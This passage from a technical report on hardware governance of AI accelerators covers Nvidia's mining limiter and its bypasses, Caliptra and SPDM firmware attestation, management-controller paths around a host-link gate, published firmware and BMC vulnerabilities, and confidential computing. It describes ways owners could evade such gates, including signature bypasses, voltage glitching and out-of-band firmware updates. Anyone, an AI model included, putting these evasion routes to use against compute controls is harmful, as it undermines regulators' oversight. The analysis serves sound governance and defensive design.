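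### Modified firmware on older cards

The limiter relied partly on the card rejecting altered firmware. Nvidia had required signed firmware since the GeForce 900 series, whose chips contain a small security processor called Falcon. In August 2023, TechPowerUp (2023) reported that two new tools, OMGVflash and NVflashk, written independently by hobbyists, bypassed some of these checks.

On cards up to the RTX 20 series, the tools could install firmware that the user had modified. On later cards, including the RTX 30 series that had the limiter, they could install only unmodified Nvidia-signed firmware made for another manufacturer's version of a card. The tools therefore did not let users edit the limiter's firmware, and they appeared almost a year after Nvidia had dropped the limiter. Jon Peddie Research notes that installing another manufacturer's firmware worked even on the RTX 4090, then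 Nvidia's newest flagship.

The first bypass defeated the signature check, while the second used validly signed firmware for a different product. A gate that checks firmware can stop the second kind only if the chip checks which device the firmware is for, without relying on the program that installs it.

### What carries over to AI accelerators

Recognising AI training is probably harder than recognising Ethereum mining. Every Ethereum miner had to compute the same function because the network would reject any other result, so miners could rearrange the work but not replace it. An AI developer can change a model's structure, number format and batch size and still end up with a useful model. Developers would therefore have more ways to evade the automated scanning in the flexHEG proposal than miners had to evade the limiter.

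AI companies would also have at least as strong a financial motive as miners did. Smith estimated in March 2021 that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could make about $5 a day in profit. Halving the card's hash rate would remove at least half of that unless its power use fell by more than half, so a bypass was worth roughly $2,500 a day to the owner of 1,000 cards. Owners didn't have to develop one themselves, because NiceHash could write the software once and give it to everyone. An AI company with 100,000 accelerators could likewise spread the cost of a software bypass over all of them. Flexible designs such as flexHEG would make evasion much more expensive if the only way around the gate were to open each chip's enclosure separately.

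Any gate that relies on signatures can approve something by mistake, even if its tamper protection is excellent. The damage depends on what the signature permits. Nvidia's faulty driver let an RTX 3060 mine at full speed in some configurations for as long as the owner kept using that driver, whereas a mistaken approval in WADJET would permit only one job. Kernel approvals that expired after a few weeks could limit the damage to somewhere between the two, but the gate would need a reliable clock.

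The limiter had other weaknesses that a gate at the host interface would not necessarily share. It had no tamper-resistant enclosure, and without an allowlist it had to detect every version of the forbidden work. A gate that accepted only approved AI kernels would refuse a mining program without having to identify it as mining. Miners could try to build the hash function out of approved matrix operations, but emulating its bit operations would probably be far too slow to make money. Training would remain much harder to block than mining, because it uses the same matrix multiplications as permitted inference.

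The limiter also had no legal force, so NiceHash could advertise its bypass openly and miners could install it without fear of a penalty. A company that broke a legal limit on AI training would have to hide the work from inspectors and rely on its engineers to keep quiet. The law could also bind the chipmaker. Nvidia was free to leave the RTX 3090 unrestricted and to end the limit with a driver update. A chipmaker that acted as the approval authority for its own accelerators could likewise exempt products or lift the limit, unless someone else had the power to stop it.

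## Caliptra and SPDM: checking and attesting accelerator firmware

Nvidia could remove its mining limiter without anyone else's approval because the cards checked only Nvidia's signature. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, checks the chip owner's signature as well as the manufacturer's. Engineers from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft contribute to it, so it is an obvious place to add a check for an outside authority's approval, although it covers only firmware, not kernels.

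Caliptra began in the Open Compute Project (OCP), where data-centre operators and their suppliers share hardware designs. The version 2.1 specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes a block that has its own small processor and should take up less than one square millimetre of a large chip. The project expects chipmakers to use the published circuits and firmware unchanged.

A chipmaker can use Caliptra in passive or subsystem mode. In passive mode, the chipmaker's own code starts the chip and gives Caliptra a hash of each piece of firmware, which Caliptra stores and reports. In subsystem mode, which CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* lists as new in version 2.0, Caliptra also checks the other firmware and signals when it may run.

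### Starting an accelerator in subsystem mode

Suppose an operator switches on a server whose accelerator uses Caliptra in subsystem mode. The boot has seven main steps:

1. Read-only code starts in Caliptra and in the manufacturer control unit (MCU), a second small processor on the chip. Nobody can rewrite this code after manufacture.
2. Caliptra's hardware reads an encrypted secret from the chip's fuses, which are bits that someone can set once and never clear. It decrypts the secret, derives the chip's identity from it, and erases the decrypted copy.
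3. The server's baseboard management controller (BMC) sends Caliptra's firmware over a management bus.
4. Caliptra's read-only code checks the firmware's signatures and version, records its hash and starts it.
5. The BMC sends a manifest, a signed list that includes the hashes of the chip's other firmware. Caliptra checks its signature.
6. The BMC sends the MCU's firmware. Caliptra puts it in memory that the MCU cannot yet access, hashes it and compares the hash with the manifest. If they match, Caliptra sets a "go" bit and the MCU runs the firmware.
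7. The MCU fetches the remaining firmware and asks Caliptra to check each piece against the manifest.

In step 4, Caliptra first checks the list of keys belonging to the manufacturer, which the specification calls the vendor. The list arrives with the firmware, and Caliptra rejects it if its hash does not match the one stored in the fuses. Each party signs with a conventional algorithm and, in the newer format, also with one designed to resist quantum computers.

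The owner's signature works differently because the owner's fuses can be blank. If they contain a key hash, Caliptra refuses firmware not signed with that key. If they are blank, Caliptra accepts whichever owner key arrives with the firmware and includes the key's hash in its reports, so the signature only identifies the signer.

Caliptra can also reject firmware that has valid signatures. The vendor can revoke a key by setting a fuse, and firmware will not start if its security version number is below the minimum in the fuses. Neither method withdraws just one release, because revoking a key affects everything the vendor signed with it and raising the minimum excludes all lower versions. A fuse can turn off the version check for operators who prevent rollback in some other way.

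### Identity keys that depend on the firmware

Caliptra gets its identity keys through DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. Each stage of the boot derives a new secret from the previous secret and a hash of the next firmware:

S₁ = f(S₀, hash of the first firmware stage and the security settings)

S₂ = f(S₁, hash of the main firmware)

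S₀ comes from the chip's own secret, and f is a one-way function, so knowing S₂ does not reveal S₁. Each secret produces a key pair. Each stage signs a certificate containing the next stage's public key and hash, and keeps its own secret from that stage.

If an attacker changes one bit of the main firmware, S₂ changes and so does the key pair. The altered firmware cannot sign with the original firmware's key, and its new certificate contains the wrong hash. It would need S₁ to impersonate the original firmware, but it never receives S₁.

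The security settings matter because genuine firmware offers little protection on a chip whose debug port is open. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* therefore treats configuration as a separate input from code. When someone unlocks debugging on a Caliptra chip, the hardware clears its secrets and switches to a publicly known debug value. The chip can still run, but it can no longer prove its identity with a signature.

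The certificates lead back to one that the vendor issued at the factory. An owner can mix new random values into the chip's identity by burning them into two small sets of fuses. This protects an honest owner if a thief copied the chip's secret before delivery, but it does not protect a regulator from an owner, who could extract the secret and any added values and use them to forge the chip's reports. Because each chip has its own secret, the owner would have to repeat the extraction for every chip.

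### An SPDM exchange

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry group DMTF, defines how a device proves its identity and reports its firmware to another computer. wolfSSL's *Caliptra* describes it as the protocol for when a third party needs a machine to identify itself. A typical exchange between a host, called the requester, and an accelerator has five steps:

1. The two sides agree on a protocol version and a set of cryptographic algorithms.
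2. The host asks for the accelerator's certificates and checks that they lead back to a manufacturer it trusts.
3. The host sends a random number as a challenge. The accelerator signs it together with a record of the earlier messages. An attacker cannot reuse an old answer because the number is new each time.
4. The host asks for the measurements, which include the firmware hashes and settings. The accelerator sends them with a signature that covers another random number, and the host compares them with approved values.
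5. If both sides want a protected connection, they agree on session keys. Nvidia's confidential computing mode uses keys from such a session to encrypt traffic between the driver and the GPU.

On a chip with Caliptra, another processor handles the SPDM exchange and requests the signatures from Caliptra. Caliptra signs with a key only while the measurements in the key's certificate match the chip's current state.

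The current measurements may not be enough, because Caliptra can update its firmware without a restart. Suppose a chip updates from version A to B and then to C, and B has a serious flaw. An attacker might have used that flaw to tamper with data that C now relies on, even though C itself is sound.

Caliptra therefore also keeps cumulative measurements in registers that firmware can add to but not overwrite. For each update, the hardware hashes the register's old value together with the new measurement and stores the result. A log lists the updates in order. The verifier repeats the hashing from the log, confirms that the result matches the register, and looks for version B in the log. Malicious firmware could falsify the log, but the recomputed hash would no longer match the register.

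SPDM does not tell the host what to do with the answer, so an owner who controls the host can ignore it.

### Whether a failed check stops the chip

The main standards cover different parts of the work. NIST SP 800-193, a set of guidelines on firmware resilience, covers protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting corruption, and recovering from it. According to CHIPS Alliance, devices that follow it must verify firmware before running it and be able to block rollbacks to old versions with known flaws. They should also be able to start a recovery themselves, but this is not required.

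The Open Compute Project (OCP) secure boot specification requires each component to anchor a trusted public key, use it to verify its firmware, and have some way to revoke firmware after signing. OCP's attestation specification requires each device to have a cryptographic identity with which to sign its reports. The attestation specification concerns the quality of the report, so a device could satisfy it while running firmware that the verifier would reject.

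Caliptra combines these functions but leaves important decisions to the chipmaker.

| Event | What Caliptra does | What happens to the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's own firmware fails the check at power-on | Refuses to run it and signals a fatal error | The chipmaker decides how the rest of the chip responds |
| An update to Caliptra's firmware fails the check | Rejects it and signals a non-fatal error | It can keep running |
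| Other firmware fails the check in subsystem mode | Leaves the go bit unset | The firmware stays blocked if the chipmaker has built the chip to obey the bit |
| Other firmware is unapproved in passive mode | Stores and reports its hash | It runs unless the chipmaker's own code stops it |
| The chip supplies more than eight measurements before Caliptra's firmware starts | Has no room for the rest | It can run, but the chipmaker must disable attestation until the next power cycle |

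A chip can therefore use Caliptra in passive mode, report everything accurately and still run firmware that nobody outside the manufacturer has approved. An admission gate would need subsystem mode and circuits that keep each of the accelerator's processors stopped until its go bit is set. The specification prohibits firmware from running before Caliptra authorises it, but for circuits outside the Caliptra subsystem, it only recommends how to enforce this.

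### Adding a regulator's signature

Caliptra already requires two parties to agree, so adding a regulator as a third would mostly mean extending the existing format. The regulator could be a national agency or a body set up under a treaty.

| Part of the specification | Current design | Change for a third signer |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses | Hashes of the vendor's and owner's keys | A third key hash, which the factory must set, and fuses for revoking the regulator's keys |
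| Firmware package | Two sets of keys and signatures | A third set, about 7.5 kilobytes if it uses the owner's format |
| Read-only code | A 12-step check of Caliptra's firmware | Extra steps to check the regulator's keys and signatures |
| Manifest for other firmware | A signature that Caliptra verifies with keys from its own firmware package | A signature from the regulator as well |
| Attestation certificates | Hashes of the vendor's and owner's keys | A hash of the regulator's keys |

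If the regulator signed only Caliptra's firmware, the manufacturer could still change the firmware that controls the accelerator's computing units by issuing a new manifest. Unlike the owner's fuses, which are optional, the regulator's would have to be set, because the chip would accept anyone's key if they were blank.

The change would apply only to new chips, because nobody can rewrite the read-only code in existing ones. It would also need the consortium's agreement, since Caliptra's hardware has to be the same for every adopter.

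A regulator could avoid most of this by using the owner's slot. The factory would burn the regulator's key hash into the owner fuses, and the existing read-only code would reject Caliptra firmware that the regulator had not signed. The actual owner would lose its veto, although the regulator could agree to sign only releases the owner had requested. The chip would still need a manifest check that required the regulator's signature.

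OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, uses a different model, in which only the chip's creator can sign certain boot stages, so the current owner cannot change them (*Secure Boot*). When a chip changes hands, the creator or the current owner must endorse the new owner's keys (*Ownership Transfer*). A regulator could similarly control a single stage that contains the rules, while the manufacturer and owner updated everything else without waiting for approval. This would work only if the other firmware could not bypass the regulator's stage.

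Requiring a third signature on every update could delay security fixes. If a regulator took three weeks to review each release, accelerators would remain exposed to known flaws for three weeks after the manufacturer had fixed them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of update could need approval from different parties. A routine repair might need only the vendor's and owner's approval, while a change to the approval rules would also need the regulator's. But someone would have to classify each update, and a manufacturer could present a significant change as a repair.

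A signature that the chip checks only at boot has no effect on an accelerator that stays switched on. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, proposed a security module that would stop a chip from operating unless its firmware was up to date. The chip would also need a licence, renewed periodically by the manufacturer or a regulator, where the rules required one. CNAS estimated that leading companies could build this in 18 months to four years. Many of the parts already exist in commercial chips, but their designers did not generally expect a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

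### Who uses Caliptra

CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the circuit design for Caliptra 2.1 in October 2025. Talks at OCP's summit in mid-October 2026 will cover version 2.2, which will add a USB connection for loading firmware (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). Version 2.1 seems to be the current release, at least until then.

It is less clear which accelerators contain Caliptra. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that the design would go into every data-centre chip from Microsoft, Google, AMD and Nvidia. CHIPS Alliance's 2025 and 2026 announcements list all four companies as partners or members, but neither names an accelerator that ships with Caliptra. The companies' support shows that they want a common design, but a regulator would still have to find out which products use it and in which mode.

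The companies already attest some of their hardware by other means. Nvidia's H100 has its own security processor and attestation report. CNAS notes that Google remotely checks whether chips in its data centres have been compromised. AMD's server processors include firmware and microcode versions in the reports that protected virtual machines can request, but those reports cover the host processor, not AMD's accelerators.

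In all these systems, the manufacturer normally issues the certificates that identify the chip. OCP is working on a way for operators and their customers to install their own certificates, and CHIPS Alliance expects this method to become part of SPDM 1.5. A regulator could use it to register accelerators under its own certificates. This would help the regulator recognise the chips but would not let it block their firmware.

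### How firmware checks have failed

In February 2025, Google's security researchers disclosed that they could make AMD processors accept microcode that AMD had not signed. Microcode is low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. AMD's signature check hashed the microcode with AES-CMAC, a function that is safe for this purpose only while its key is secret, because anyone with the key can construct different inputs that give the same output. The affected processors all used the same key, which AMD had taken from an example in a NIST publication, so the researchers could construct microcode that passed the check.

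The attack required administrator access to the machine, which an owner always has. AMD fixed the check with updates that replaced the hash function early in the boot, before an attacker could load anything. An owner who wanted to run forged microcode could decline the update, but customers of protected virtual machines can detect this because the attestation report shows whether the processor has the fix.

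An attacker can defeat even a well-designed signature check by voltage glitching, which Petrie and Aarne describe. Disturbing the power supply at the exact moment of the check can make the processor skip or miscalculate a step. *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, a 2021 paper that the Caliptra specification cites, demonstrated this attack on the security processor in AMD's server chips. The researchers ran their own firmware on it and extracted secrets that they could use to forge attestation reports. AMD could not fully repair chips it had already sold, because the glitch affected their read-only code.

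Caliptra is designed to make glitching harder by repeating critical decisions, checking fuse values for errors before using them, and monitoring the chip's operating conditions. An outside review by the security company NCC Group (2023) set out to test these countermeasures, among other things. However, the specification leaves the physical design to chipmakers and excludes attacks that open the chip's package. CHIPS Alliance worries about supply-chain attackers, who, like a chip's owner, have almost unlimited time to experiment on it.

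Caliptra has also had software flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes one from June 2026. Caliptra's firmware handled the result of an internal function incorrectly, so an attacker could bypass its check of the MCU's firmware during an update without a restart. Corrected firmware can fix this, but the vendor would also have to raise the minimum version in the fuses to stop a hostile owner from going back to the flawed version.

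The second flaw, made public in August 2026, is in the read-only code. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) explains that hostile MCU firmware could make Caliptra read an update from memory that the MCU could still change. Caliptra verified the update in that memory before loading it, so an attacker could replace it between the two steps. The Linux driver for the Raspberry Pi's GPU avoids the same problem by checking a private copy of each command.

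Caliptra's reports also still gave the hash of the firmware that had passed the check, not the hash of its replacement, so the chip would have looked approved to a remote verifier. The flaw is permanent in any chip that has it, but the attack works only if Caliptra and the MCU share unprotected memory, so some chipmakers may be able to prevent it by restricting access to that memory.

### Kernels that run after the boot

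An admission gate would still benefit from reliable firmware checks. ASCEND-CC, for example, uses the accelerator's firmware to check the order of kernels, so an owner who could replace that firmware could remove the check. A regulator's signature on the firmware would protect any such checks in it.

Neither Caliptra nor SPDM requires firmware to contain rules about kernels. A chipmaker could write firmware that hashes each kernel as the host loads it and adds the hash to one of the registers that Caliptra leaves free for other measurements. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has 77 kernel names, this might add about a hundred entries each time the model starts. Recording every launch would be impractical, because there are hundreds of launches per token and Caliptra's designers meant it for occasional tasks such as starting a system, not for work on the accelerator's data path.

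Without kernel hashes, an attestation report covers only firmware and settings, so an accelerator with genuine firmware would give the same measurements after a day of approved inference as after a day of forbidden training. With a hash of every kernel, a verifier would also learn which code the host had loaded, but the same GEMM kernel can serve both inference and training.

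## Management controllers and other paths around the host link

Caliptra's firmware reaches the chip over a management bus, so a gate that covered only the PCIe link would miss it. A data-centre accelerator has several of these out-of-band paths, which bypass the gated link. Some can only slow the accelerator or switch it off, while others can change its firmware or the contents of its memory.

### What a management controller can do to a GPU

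The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators repair a server remotely even when the main processor is off. On many GPU servers, the board that holds the GPUs has a second controller, which receives commands from the BMC, as DMTF's *GPU Profile Use Cases* shows. Nvidia calls its version the HGX management controller (HMC).

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, for example, links 72 GPUs, four in each compute tray. An administrator logs in to a tray's BMC through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. Inside a server, management messages often travel over SMBus, a slow two-wire bus based on the older I2C. One standard, MCTP (Management Component Transport Protocol), delivers many of these messages, and another, PLDM (Platform Level Data Model), defines what some of them mean, including those that update firmware. DMTF's *MCTP and PLDM Enhacements for OCP Use Cases* compares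 MCTP's role inside a computer to that of TCP/IP on the internet.

According to Nvidia's *Redfish API*, a BMC username and password are enough to set power limits for a tray's GPUs and processors. In its example for the related DGX B200, a GPU's limit can range from 200 to 1,000 watts. Google's published BMC software also has a command to limit an Nvidia GPU's clock speed. Graphcore's *C600 PCIe SMBus Interface* lists similar controls for a different AI accelerator.

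Changing these limits could undermine a rule that works by slowing the accelerator, though it does not let an owner run an unapproved kernel. Nvidia's GPUs already have some protection against such changes. Nvidia's *Managing Power Capping* explains that a GPU can receive power limits from its own firmware, the host and the management bus, and obeys the strictest, so an owner could not use the BMC to lift a cap that a gate had set through the host.

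Outsiders cannot confirm that a BMC has only these controls. For the full specification of out-of-band management on Nvidia's eight-GPU Hopper board, the company's *Collateral References* gives only a document number in its partner library.

### Firmware updates outside the PCIe link

A BMC can also deliver firmware. Nvidia's update guide for its Grace Blackwell servers says that administrators can update GPU firmware out of band but not through the host's operating system. This presumably refers to firmware stored with the GPU, because the driver supplies the main control processor's firmware each time the GPU starts. A gate on the host interface could therefore check the firmware that the driver supplies but miss updates to the stored firmware.

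According to Lenovo, a single upload of HMC firmware on a GB300 NVL72, the successor to the GB200 rack, automatically updates the processor and GPU firmware too. Nvidia lists ten separate firmware packages for the whole rack, including ones for the network cards, the NVLink switches and the power supplies. An approval authority would have to decide which of these packages can affect the gate.

Nvidia signs the GPU packages, so an owner should not be able to install modified firmware this way. Without rollback protection, the owner might still install an older signed version. Nvidia could also release a signed version that leaves out the authority's checks.

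### NVLink, network cards and debug ports

A kernel running on one GPU can use NVLink to read and write another GPU's memory. If an owner removed the gate from one of the NVL72's 18 compute trays, the four GPUs in that tray could run any kernel, use the other 68 GPUs' memory as storage, or change weights there after a gate had checked them. The 68 gated GPUs would still run only approved kernels, as long as NVLink traffic could not alter their code or command queues.

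Network cards can also bypass the host link. In a large training run, they write data from other servers straight into GPU memory by DMA. Servers often connect a network card and a GPU to the same PCIe switch, so a gate between the host and that switch would miss the card's writes. A gate directly in front of the GPU, where ccAI puts its controller, would receive them.

The card's own firmware matters too, especially if the card is serving as the interlock in a flexHEG retrofit. By default, the host can modify the firmware on Nvidia's BlueField network cards. An administrator can prevent this by enabling a restricted mode, but does so through the card's BMC, which the owner normally controls.

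Debug ports can give the most control. Engineers use a port called JTAG to stop a processor, inspect its memory and change what it runs. A PCIe connector has pins for JTAG and SMBus that are separate from its data lanes. On one Nvidia network card, the JTAG pins are not connected, according to Nvidia's *PCI Express Interface*. This prevents JTAG access through the connector, but someone who opens the server may find other JTAG contacts on the board.

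| Path | What it can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMC over SMBus or I2C | Power limits, clock limits, and whether the GPU is on | The GPU obeys the strictest power limit |
| Firmware update by PLDM | The GPU's stored firmware | The firmware needs Nvidia's signature |
| NVLink | Memory contents of other GPUs | Page tables determine which memory is reachable |
| Network card | Memory contents | The driver determines which memory is reachable |
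| Unlocked debug port | Potentially memory, settings and running code | It usually requires physical access |

### The AMI login flaw

In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's BMC software, MegaRAC, that let attackers bypass the login remotely. On 25 June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of those known to be exploited. It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

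GCVE's *CVE-2024-54085* (2025) lists the flaw as affecting MegaRAC versions from 12.0 until 12.7 and from 13.0 until 13.5. CISA gave US federal agencies until 16 July to apply AMI's fix or stop using the product, but did not say how many servers attackers had reached. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085* links to an Ars Technica article that put the number of servers at risk in the thousands.

Nobody has publicly reported that the attackers targeted accelerators, but MegaRAC can control these devices. AMI's *NVIDIA GPGPU Accelerator Pack* (2024) describes an add-on that lets an administrator cap power, enable or disable devices, and update GPU firmware on servers with Nvidia GPUs, including the GB200 and GB300. An attacker who got into a vulnerable BMC with this add-on could have slowed the GPUs, disabled them or sent them firmware, although the GPUs should have rejected any firmware without a valid signature.

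In September 2025, Nvidia fixed a flaw in its GB200, GB300 and B300 systems that could give a BMC administrator the same powers over the HMC, including the ability to run code on it (INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes the effects). OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) records a similar flaw in the eight-GPU Hopper board, rated 8.1 out of 10 for severity. An intruder might have been able to combine either flaw with the AMI one to reach the HMC, the controller closest to the GPUs.

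### Supermicro's three rounds of fixes

The other incident concerns the signature check on the BMC's own firmware. In January 2025, the server maker Supermicro patched a flaw that could let altered firmware pass this check. Researchers at the security company Binarly then found a way around the patch, as well as a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Ivanov (2025) disclosed both in September in *Broken Trust*. The researchers got past the next patches too, and Supermicro released a third set in January 2026.

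Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* warns that altered firmware could take over the BMC completely, survive a restart and give the attacker access to the host's operating system. The attacker could then send an attached accelerator any kernel the host can. A working gate on the PCIe link would still check those kernels, but not the instructions the BMC sends over the management bus.

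Binarly tested two motherboard models, and the first of the two affected validation methods is common across Supermicro's products. Neither Binarly nor Supermicro's patch history gives the number of affected servers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025) records no known attacks using the first of the September flaws as of that month.

*Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) confirms that the January 2026 patches stop the known attacks and block downgrades to the vulnerable versions on the two boards. However, Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys on either board. On one board, the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, so an attacker who already controls that system might be able to bypass them. Enabling that board's hardware root of trust had not stopped the researchers' last attack.

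An owner already has the BMC password, so the AMI flaw mainly helps an intruder, such as the one the SL5 standard is meant to stop. The Supermicro flaws could also help the owner. If a regulator relied on signed BMC firmware to refuse unapproved updates, an owner could use such a flaw to install firmware without that restriction.

### Closing the paths

One remedy is to send management traffic through the gate. MCTP can run over PCIe, and firmware images are much easier to check than GPU commands because they are infrequent and the gate can compare each one with its allowlist. But Cisco explains that management over PCIe works only while the host is fully powered on, and that software typically falls back to a slower bus such as I2C when it isn't. The gate would therefore also need standby power and control of that bus.

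Petrie and Aarne consider replacing the BMC with a secured one. Some servers put the BMC on a card called a data-centre secure control module (DC-SCM), which operators can replace without changing the motherboard. The NVL72 uses a slightly smaller card with the same electrical connections. A flexHEG version could block unapproved firmware and record power use, and developers could probably modify it without slowing the accelerator. But the card is not on the accelerator's main data path, so it could not block kernels, and an owner might be able to feed it false readings. The owner could also put the original card back unless the GPUs would not run without the secured one.

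Manufacturers can permanently disable debug ports with a fuse. This is cheap, but engineers could not use the port to examine a faulty chip. Clearing the chip's secrets when someone unlocks debugging, as Caliptra does, would not stop the accelerator from computing. The GPU and every controller that can reach it would need protection. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Hopper HGX 8-GPU* (2025) classifies the Hopper HMC flaw as the exposure of an internal component to an unsafe level of debug access.

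The most thorough remedy is for the accelerator itself to reject unapproved items, because this works whichever path an item took. For firmware, this would mean checking the authority's signature as well as Nvidia's. The accelerator could not check every NVLink or network write for approval, but it could keep its code and command queues in memory that those writes cannot reach. Only the accelerator's manufacturer could make these changes.

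Encryption could also exclude ungated accelerators. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each guarantee processor creates a key for its accelerator's outgoing data and shares it only with approved recipients. An accelerator without a guarantee processor could not read the traffic or send data that the others would accept. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing power. But each accelerator uses the same key for all its recipients, so an attacker who broke into one recipient could forge data from every accelerator that sends to it.

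Enclosing the whole server would protect the debug contacts and management wiring, but not the BMC's network connection, which would need its own gate. On an NVL72, NVLink connections also run outside the tray, so the enclosure would have to cover the whole rack unless those links were encrypted.

A larger enclosure is more likely to contain something that needs repair. If each GPU has a 5% chance of failing in a year, a four-GPU tray has about a 19% chance of at least one failure, and a 72-GPU rack has about a 98% chance. Over four years, the rack would lose about 13 GPUs. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spares so that nobody has to open the enclosure. They expect this to be easier in an NVL72, whose GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grid of AI chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between others.

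### The conflict with remote repair

Operators depend on the BMC most when the host has stopped working. On a DGX B300, they can use it to read logs, check sensors and restart the system remotely, according to Nvidia's *Redfish APIs Support*. Nvidia's software list for the GB200 NVL72 also includes a service for automatic hardware recovery. If every repair needed approval, a minor fault could leave expensive accelerators idle for hours.

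A gate could avoid much of this by allowing any management command that only reads information, stops the accelerator or slows it down. An owner cannot use these commands to run unapproved computations, provided that a restart does not erase the gate's records. A gate like WADJET would also need a new key after each restart.

Firmware updates and debugging would still need approval, as would the out-of-band error injection that the Open Compute Project includes in its accelerator requirements. The authority could approve a recovery image for each component in advance, so operators could restore a failed server at any hour. This would not help if the recovery image itself had a security flaw. CISA set its deadline for the AMI flaw 21 days after listing it, so a three-week review would have taken all the available time.

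## Nvidia's confidential computing mode: encrypted commands and inspection

Nvidia's confidential computing mode encrypts most of the traffic on the host link, so a gate there cannot read or check that traffic. A hospital, for example, can rent a GPU in this mode and run a model on patient records without showing the cloud provider the records, the model or the commands. Nvidia introduced the mode with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* now also lists the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations.

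### How the customer and the GPU set up a private channel

The mode needs a host processor with a TEE that covers a whole virtual machine, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The customer's programs and Nvidia's driver run inside this confidential virtual machine. The host's operating system and administrators stay outside. Gu and colleagues, most of whom work at IBM, reconstructed the setup on an H100:

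1. The GPU starts with signed firmware and turns on a firewall. Most of its memory becomes a protected region that the host cannot read or change over PCIe.
2. The driver and the GPU's main control processor agree on a master secret through SPDM. Both sides derive 44 keys from it.
3. Software in the virtual machine requests the GPU's attestation report. It asks Nvidia whether any of the GPU's certificates have been revoked, then compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values.
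4. If everything matches, the customer can set the GPU to its ready state.

These steps let the customer check the GPU, but they do not make the GPU check the customer's software.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so data travels through a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in the buffer, and one of the GPU's copy engines fetches it and decrypts it into the protected region. A counter makes decryption fail if the host resends old data. According to Nvidia, kernels and command buffers are also encrypted and signed before they cross the PCIe link.

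To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read the H100's 16 MB of register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in all. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned something other than zero or an error, compared with 0.02% (1,042 reads) with it on. Because most of the registers are undocumented, outsiders cannot tell whether the ones that still return values are harmless.

### Which transfers are protected

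Gu and colleagues identified six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Path | What they found protected | What they found exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's requests to the main control processor | Contents of requests and replies | Message headers and queue positions |
| Driver's memory transfers through that processor | Contents | Timing that hints at a transfer's size |
| Reports of memory errors | Contents | A pointer that moves with each error |
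| Unified memory, which moves data between host and GPU automatically | Data and most commands | The queue and completion signals of the channel that sets it up |
| Erasing memory before reuse | Commands cannot be altered | Commands are readable, and completion signals can be altered |
| CUDA programs | Unknown | Unknown |

The first path has the most serious weakness. An attacker on the host cannot forge a request, but might be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder requests by changing the queue positions.

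The last path matters most to an admission gate because it carries kernels, their arguments and launch commands. Nvidia's CUDA libraries are closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could observe only which keys the libraries fetched and when they called an encryption library. They say their account of how CUDA protects a launch is speculation. Nvidia's statement that it encrypts kernels and commands is plausible, but they could not confirm it.

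A gate might use the exposed sizes and timing to guess what a GPU is doing. That would be a poor basis for a rule, because Gu and colleagues reported the leaks to Nvidia and recommended closing them.

### Encryption between GPUs and on the PCIe link

Gu and colleagues tested one GPU at a time. For larger jobs, Hopper has a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight GPUs and four NVLink switches to one confidential virtual machine. According to Nvidia, this mode encrypts traffic with the host but leaves NVLink unencrypted to improve performance, so an interlock on a Hopper server could still read what the GPUs send each other.

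Blackwell has hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed. A user in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* confirms that their eight-GPU B200 systems work with driver 590. StorageReview (2026) reports that every bus is encrypted in the Vera Rubin version of the NVL72 rack.

The PCIe link is changing more slowly. As of driver 590, Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers. The planned replacement encrypts traffic in the PCIe hardware and lets an attested GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly. It would protect control traffic as well as data, so a gate on the link could inspect even less. Linux 6.19 added initial support for the replacement in February 2026.

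### Four places to put the check

A regulator could forbid the mode, but customers would then lose their protection from the cloud provider. The alternatives below keep some of that protection. All four would stop a customer from running unapproved kernels, so the third column lists only what else the customer gives up.

| Where the check happens | Who must trust whom | What else the customer loses | What an inspector could learn |
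|---|---|---|---|
| A gate that holds the session keys | The customer must trust the gate's maker and anyone who can update it | Secrecy from the gate | Anything the gate passes on |
| The customer's TEE | The approval authority must trust the processor makers and the site's physical security | Full control of the virtual machine | Which checker is running |
| The GPU's command processor | The customer and the authority must trust the GPU's maker | Little | Which checking firmware the GPU has |
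| A gate that receives hashes and signed statements | The gate must trust whoever produces the statements | Some privacy about its software | Which known kernels ran, and possibly their sizes |

#### Giving the gate the keys

The gate could set up one encrypted session with the driver and another with the GPU. It would decrypt each message, check it and re-encrypt it for the other side. The security controller in ccAI already encrypts and decrypts traffic at this point on the link, with little effect on speed.

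SPDM is designed to prevent this kind of interception. The gate has no certificate identifying it as an Nvidia GPU, so an unmodified driver would reject it. Either Nvidia would have to change the driver to accept gates, or the customer would have to install a driver that accepts them.

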